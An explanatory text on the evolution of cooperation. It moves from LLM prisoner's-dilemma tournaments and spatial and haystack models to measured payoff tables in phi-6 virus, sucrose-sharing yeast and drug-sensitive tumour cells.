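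In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with selection in which language models played against ten classic strategies, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A population of 24 began with two copies of each player. After each phase they multiplied a player's number of copies by the square of its relative score and rounded the result. When matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, they lasted about 1.3 rounds on average, too few for tit-for-tat to gain ground on defectors. The only survivors were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated in 2 per cent of its moves, and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and died out. When the chance of ending was 25 per cent, the number of copies of each player never changed, which they interpret as a balance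 between strategies. Rounding could also explain it, since a player with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third. They ran each tournament only once, and both models are small and now old.

### Detecting reciprocity

Whether repeated play matters depends on whether the same individuals meet more than once and whether they respond to what happened before. An individual's response can be measured as how often it cooperates after its partner has cooperated, minus how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. This difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a type that always does the same thing.

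Pooling everyone's moves can give a false positive for reciprocity. If cooperators mostly meet cooperators, a partner's cooperation will predict an individual's own even though nobody is responding to anyone. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) finds that assortment and responsiveness have symmetric effects on whether cooperation increases in the donation game. They are still different causes, because ending matches after one round would remove the effect of reciprocity and leave assortment in place.

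Classifying individuals from a few moves is also risky. When tit-for-tat players make up a tenth of the ten-round population, they defect on 81 per cent of their moves because most of their partners are defectors. An observer could easily mistake them for defectors just before they take over.

### Spatial structure

In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square grid, where each individual plays only with its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three simulations of this kind, each with payoffs ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma.

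| T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Everyone defects by generation 6 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Both types persist, in a cycle between two states |
| 1.61 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 | Both types persist, in constantly changing patterns |

In a well-mixed population, all three sets of payoffs would eliminate cooperators. For example, with the second set, F0 = 0 and the fitness-proportional rule, cooperators fall from 90 per cent to below 1 per cent in 30 generations.

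A single defector shows how the cycle arises. Suppose each individual plays its eight neighbours once, and each cell then takes the type of the highest scorer among its occupant and those neighbours. With the second set of payoffs, a lone defector in a population of cooperators scores 8 × 1.2 = 9.6. Nearby cooperators score at most 8 × 1.1 = 8.8, so all eight neighbouring cells switch to defection.

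The defectors now form a three-by-three block and mostly meet each other. A defector at a corner has five cooperating neighbours and scores 6.3, and one in the middle of a side has three and scores 4.1. All eight of these defectors have a cooperating neighbour that scores more, so they switch back to cooperating. The defector in the centre has no cooperating neighbours to copy, so it keeps defecting, and the cycle starts again.

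With T = 2.8, cooperators cannot push defectors back in this way. A defector on a straight front has only three cooperating neighbours but still scores 8.9, more than the 8.8 of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. With T = 1.61, defectors lose ground along straight fronts but hold it at corners, so the outcome keeps changing with the shape of the boundary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that defection still strictly dominates cooperation in all three cases. This holds when an individual's neighbours stay as they are. With the second set of payoffs, an individual with k cooperating neighbours scores 1.1k if it cooperates and 1.1k + 0.8 if it defects. But selection compares individuals with different neighbours, and a cooperator inside a cluster of cooperators has more cooperating neighbours than a defector inside a block of defectors.

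The effective game on the grid can change between generations, because r depends on how cooperators and defectors are arranged. When there is one defector, all its partners are cooperators, as are nearly all the cooperators' partners, so r is about zero. In the three-by-three block, only 44 per cent of the defectors' partners are cooperators, so r rises to about 0.56. The payoffs have the same differences as a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, so Hamilton's rule requires r to be above 1/11 for selection to favour cooperation. The effective game is a prisoner's dilemma in the first of these generations and favours cooperation in the next.

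Moving every player to a random position before each round, with the payoffs and copying rule unchanged, tests whether spatial structure is protecting cooperators in a simulation. Cooperators and defectors then have the same chances of having cooperative neighbours, so defectors have the advantage. If cooperators persist without the shuffling but collapse with it, their arrangement was protecting them. Comparing the grid with the fitness-proportional rule would be less informative, because the copying rule would change as well as the arrangement.

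### Groups that last

Even without a grid, isolation can protect cooperators if groups stay separate for more than one generation. In the haystack model, each group starts with two random individuals, their descendants reproduce there for several generations, and then all the groups mix and new pairs form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a proof that any prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the groups stay separate for long enough.

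In the running example with F0 = 0, two generations are enough. Each founder in a pair of cooperators has 3 offspring and 9 grandchildren. In a mixed pair, the cooperator has no offspring. The defector has 5, who meet only each other and have 1 offspring each. Each founder in a pair of defectors has 1 grandchild. The effective payoffs are therefore T = 5, R = 9, P = 1 and S = 0, and cooperators take over if they make up more than a fifth of the founders.

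If the groups mixed after only one generation, the payoffs would still be 5, 3, 1 and 0, and cooperators would vanish. Checking for this effect requires knowing how long groups stay apart and counting descendants when the groups mix rather than after a single generation. Someone who observed only groups containing both cooperators and defectors would miss the effect.

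## Measuring the payoffs in living populations

Four growth measurements give the four payoffs. The growth of cooperators alone gives R, and the growth of defectors alone gives P. The growth of a few defectors in a culture of cooperators gives T, and the growth of a few cooperators in a culture of defectors gives S. If growth means the number of descendants per individual, the measurements already include the baseline, so F0 = 0 in the fitness-proportional rule.

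Growth rates have to be converted into numbers of descendants before we calculate q. Over a time t, a cell with growth rate g leaves e^(gt) descendants. Hourly rates of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore give 1.62 and 2.05 descendants after a day, so q is 0.79, whereas dividing the rates directly would give 0.67.

Growing each type alone isn't enough to tell which type will spread. Barker-Clarke, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes*, analysed payoff tables from eight published experiments on microbes and cancer cells. They found that interactions sometimes cancelled or reversed the advantage a type had when grown alone, and they recommend accounting for them. Researchers can measure these interactions by growing the types together at a range of starting ratios.

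### The virus phi-6

Phi-6 is a virus that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola*. When several viruses enter the same cell, they share the products each one makes. A virus that makes more of them is a cooperator, and one that makes less but takes a larger share is a defector.

Turner and Chao (1998), in *Sex and the evolution of intrahost competition in RNA virus phi-6*, tested whether exchanging genes speeds up adaptation. They let populations of phi-6 evolve for 250 generations, some with frequent co-infection and some with almost none. According to Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*, three populations had five viruses per bacterium and three had one virus for every 500 bacteria. If viruses enter cells at random, fewer than 1 per cent of viruses at the higher ratio have a cell to themselves, while about 0.2 per cent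 at the lower ratio share one.

The viruses that evolved with frequent co-infection had an advantage over their ancestor only when co-infection was common. In 1999 the same two biologists published a payoff table for one of these viruses, φH2, against the ancestor.

The biologists first mixed φH2 with the ancestor at five starting shares, from 10 to 90 per cent, again with five viruses per bacterium. They could tell the two apart because a mutation let the ancestor infect a second kind of bacterium. The viruses had 40 minutes to enter the cells before the biologists spread the mixture on a layer of fresh bacteria. A day later they collected the offspring and measured the factor by which the ratio of φH2 to ancestor had changed, which is f_D/f_C, or 1/q.

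φH2 gained at every starting share, and gained most when it was rare. A straight line through the results runs from 1.99, where φH2 is very rare, to 1.28, where the ancestor is very rare. At the first end, ancestors share cells almost entirely with other ancestors, so setting R to 1 makes T equal to 1.99. At the other end the factor is P/S, so P is 1.28 times S.

To find P, they let each type infect its own batch of bacteria, still at a high ratio of viruses to cells, so that no cell contained both types. They then mixed the batches equally. The fitness of φH2 relative to the ancestor was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.05. This value is P, and dividing it by 1.28 gives an S of 0.65.

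| | Shares the cell with the ancestor | Shares the cell with φH2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor (cooperator)** | R = 1 | S = 0.65 |
| **φH2 (defector)** | T = 1.99 | P = 0.83 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and each inequality depends on a different measurement. T > R depends on the 1.99, P > S on the 1.28, and R > P on the 0.83. S is measured indirectly, but small errors in it matter little. The reported slope of the line, −0.738, would put its lower end at 1.25 instead of 1.28, which changes S only to 0.66. A second defector from a separate population gave nearly the same line, and control contests between marked and unmarked ancestors showed no significant effect of starting share.

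Measuring P separately was essential. If P were 1.2 and S were higher in the same proportion, two defectors would do better than two cooperators, so there would be no dilemma. Yet φH2's expected advantage in an even mixture would fall only from 1.71 to 1.65, a difference that a competition experiment could easily miss.

The labels "cooperator" and "defector" come from these growth measurements, because nobody has confirmed how φH2 cheats. In *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, Dennehy and Turner (2004) found that a cheater infecting a cell alone produces fewer offspring than the ancestor does. One hypothesis is that when the cheater and ancestor share a cell, more of the protein shells contain the cheater's genome. Singhal and colleagues report preliminary evidence that one of the virus's three genome segments accounts for the cheater's poor performance alone, but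 they call for experiments on how it gains from sharing a cell.

### The predicted course

With the measured payoffs, the fitness ratio is

q = [x + 0.65(1 − x)] / [1.99x + 0.83(1 − x)]

It rises from 0.50 when defectors are rare to 0.78 when cooperators are rare. Starting from 99 per cent cooperators, the fitness-proportional rule gives:

| Step | Share of cooperators | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
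| 0 | 0.990 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.501 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.043 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 0.009 | 0.84 |

Each step here is one laboratory transfer rather than one virus generation, because the competition assays measured change over a transfer. Dennehy and Turner equate 50 transfers with 250 generations, or about five generations per transfer. The predicted decline from 99 to 1 per cent therefore takes about 105 virus generations, well within the length of the original experiment.

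As predicted, defectors became more common from every starting mixture, and both viruses picked at random from the co-infected populations were defectors. The speed of their spread is less certain. Each competition lasted only one transfer, so the table combines results from many short contests, not from one population followed to the end. For an even mixture, the payoffs imply that the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by a factor of 1.71 per transfer, while the line fitted to the results gives 1.62.

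Average fitness should rise and then fall as defectors spread, because T + S is 2.64, more than 2R. It peaks at about 1.13 when 60 per cent of the viruses are cooperators, and drops below the all-cooperator value when fewer than 21 per cent are. The evolving populations also gained fitness at first and lost it later. But they were adapting to their host at the same time, so the early gain may not have come from the spread of defectors.

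### When the payoffs themselves evolve

In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao let the ancestor evolve under strictly clonal conditions, with no co-infection by unrelated viruses, which gave cooperation a chance to improve. They then made the new cooperators compete with the selfish viruses and predicted from the results that the two types would coexist.

In the payoff table, S is now greater than P, while T is still greater than R. The payoffs changed because the defectors faced a different cooperator, not because they had become less selfish, and a new pair of types needs a new payoff table. Coexistence was predicted from competition results, not observed at the end of a long experiment.

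New mutations are a problem for any long test of the model. If cooperators recover halfway through, the payoffs may have been measured wrongly at the start, or a mutant may have replaced one of the original types. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by freezing samples during the experiment and repeating the competitions with them.

Co-infection also lets phi-6 exchange genome segments, so an offspring can inherit parts of both types. Singhal and colleagues note that the marker in the competition experiments was on the segment they suspect of causing the cheating. If they are right, the marker tracks cheating fairly well, but if other segments matter too, some viruses counted as cooperators or defectors are hybrids.

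### Yeast that share sugar

In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden studied cooperation in yeast that fed on sucrose. Cooperators make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, which yeast prefers. Defectors save resources by not making it. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that a cooperator captures only about 1 per cent of the simple sugars it produces, and the rest diffuse away to other cells. In most of the experiments, the two types still ended up coexisting, as in a snowdrift game.

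The 1 per cent can be enough if a little sugar helps a starving cell much more than it helps a well-fed one. Suppose each cooperator produces one unit of sugar, keeps 0.01 and shares the rest equally with the whole population. Let growth be the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and suppose cooperation reduces growth by 0.02. A lone cooperator among defectors then grows by √0.01 − 0.02 = 0.08, while the defectors don't grow. A lone defector among cooperators grows by 0.995, while the cooperators grow by 0.98. Each type outgrows the other when it is rare. If growth were instead proportional to sugar, the private share would add only 0.01 to a cooperator's growth, less than the 0.02 it loses by cooperating, and cooperators would grow more slowly than defectors at every mixture.

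Yeast defectors do not depend entirely on cooperators, because both types can also take up sucrose directly, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) note in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. MacLean and colleagues also found that a yeast population does not always do best when everyone cooperates. The phi-6 payoffs imply the same for the virus.

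### Tumour cells

Researchers have applied the same method to cancer cells that are sensitive or resistant to a drug. *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* uses an "evolutionary game assay", in which each type's growth rate is a straight-line function of the two types' proportions. The values at the ends of the two lines are the four payoffs. The calculation needs only the growth rates, so neither type has to be a cooperator.

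In an earlier experiment, Kaznatcheev and colleagues mixed lung cancer cells that were sensitive to the drug alectinib with cells that were resistant to it, using eight starting ratios. They grew the mixtures with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, a kind of connective-tissue cell found in tumours. From how the proportions changed, they predicted that both types would coexist in one of the environments with fibroblasts and that the sensitive cells would disappear in the others.

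Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2026), in *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics?*, used these data to model the number of cells as well as their proportions. They also found that fibroblasts promoted coexistence, while the drug led one type to exclude the other. Fibroblasts changed how strongly the types competed, but not their basic growth rates or the population size each could reach alone. Payoffs measured in one environment may therefore predict the wrong outcome in another, even for the same two cell types.

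### Density and leftover products

Garjani and colleagues also found that both types of cell, each grown without the other, multiplied more slowly as they became crowded, with or without fibroblasts. A two-by-two payoff table has no separate term for crowding, so the effects of crowding are included in the four payoffs. If cooperators fill their dish faster than defectors, for example, crowding will slow them sooner and make R look too small. Measuring early growth in cultures that all start at the same density reduces this bias, but the payoffs still apply only near that density.

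In phi-6, density can reverse the direction of selection. The viruses that beat their ancestor at five viruses per bacterium lose to it when nearly every virus infects a cell alone. A virus that infects alone shares the cell only with its own offspring, so its partners are not a random sample of the population.

Shared products can also outlast the individuals that made them. In Brown and Taddei's model, payoffs depend on how much of the product is present, not directly on the current share of cooperators. In one of their prisoner's dilemmas, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.5, cooperators increase for a while before dying out if the product starts more than 25 per cent above the level that a population of only cooperators would maintain. An experimenter who transfers cells along with their old growth medium could therefore measure the wrong direction of change. Washing the cells first or repeating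 the test over several transfers helps avoid this error.

### Benefits that are not proportional

Payoffs measured only when one type is rare describe the whole range of frequencies only if fitness changes linearly between the two extremes. In the yeast example with square-root growth, the values at the extremes are T = 0.995, R = 0.98, S = 0.08 and P = 0, which correctly predict coexistence. The linear formula puts the balance at 84 per cent cooperators, but the actual balance is about 6 per cent because the advantage of keeping a little sugar shrinks quickly once other cooperators are present.

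The end values can also fail to reveal coexistence. Suppose individuals form random groups of five, everyone in a group gains 5 if at least three members cooperate, and each cooperator loses 1 either way. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns 4 and a lone defector earns 5. Among defectors, a defector earns 0 and a lone cooperator earns −1. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a mixed group one individual's cooperation can bring the group up to the threshold. Cooperators therefore have the higher fitness whenever they make up between 24 and 76 per cent of the population. If they start above 24 per cent, the population settles at about 76 per cent cooperators.

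Coggan and Page describe similar S-shaped benefits in models of tumour growth factors, where an extra producer helps most when the number of producers is intermediate. They knew of no experiment that had found a strictly proportional shared benefit in a living organism. Pairwise games may also be unsuitable for viruses, because five viruses in one cell form a group rather than a pair. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) reanalyses the phi-6 data with a model of collective action instead of pairwise games. *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve from Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a model based on viruses, which gives a prisoner's dilemma when a virus's replication falls in proportion to the amount of product it makes. When this trade-off is non-linear, larger groups lead to extreme cooperators and extreme defectors, which play a snowdrift game.

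The phi-6 result is less prone to this error than a result from only the four basic cultures would be, because defectors gained at all five mixtures tested as well as at the extrapolated ends. If there had been a threshold like the one in the group example, defectors would have lost ground over a range of mixtures.
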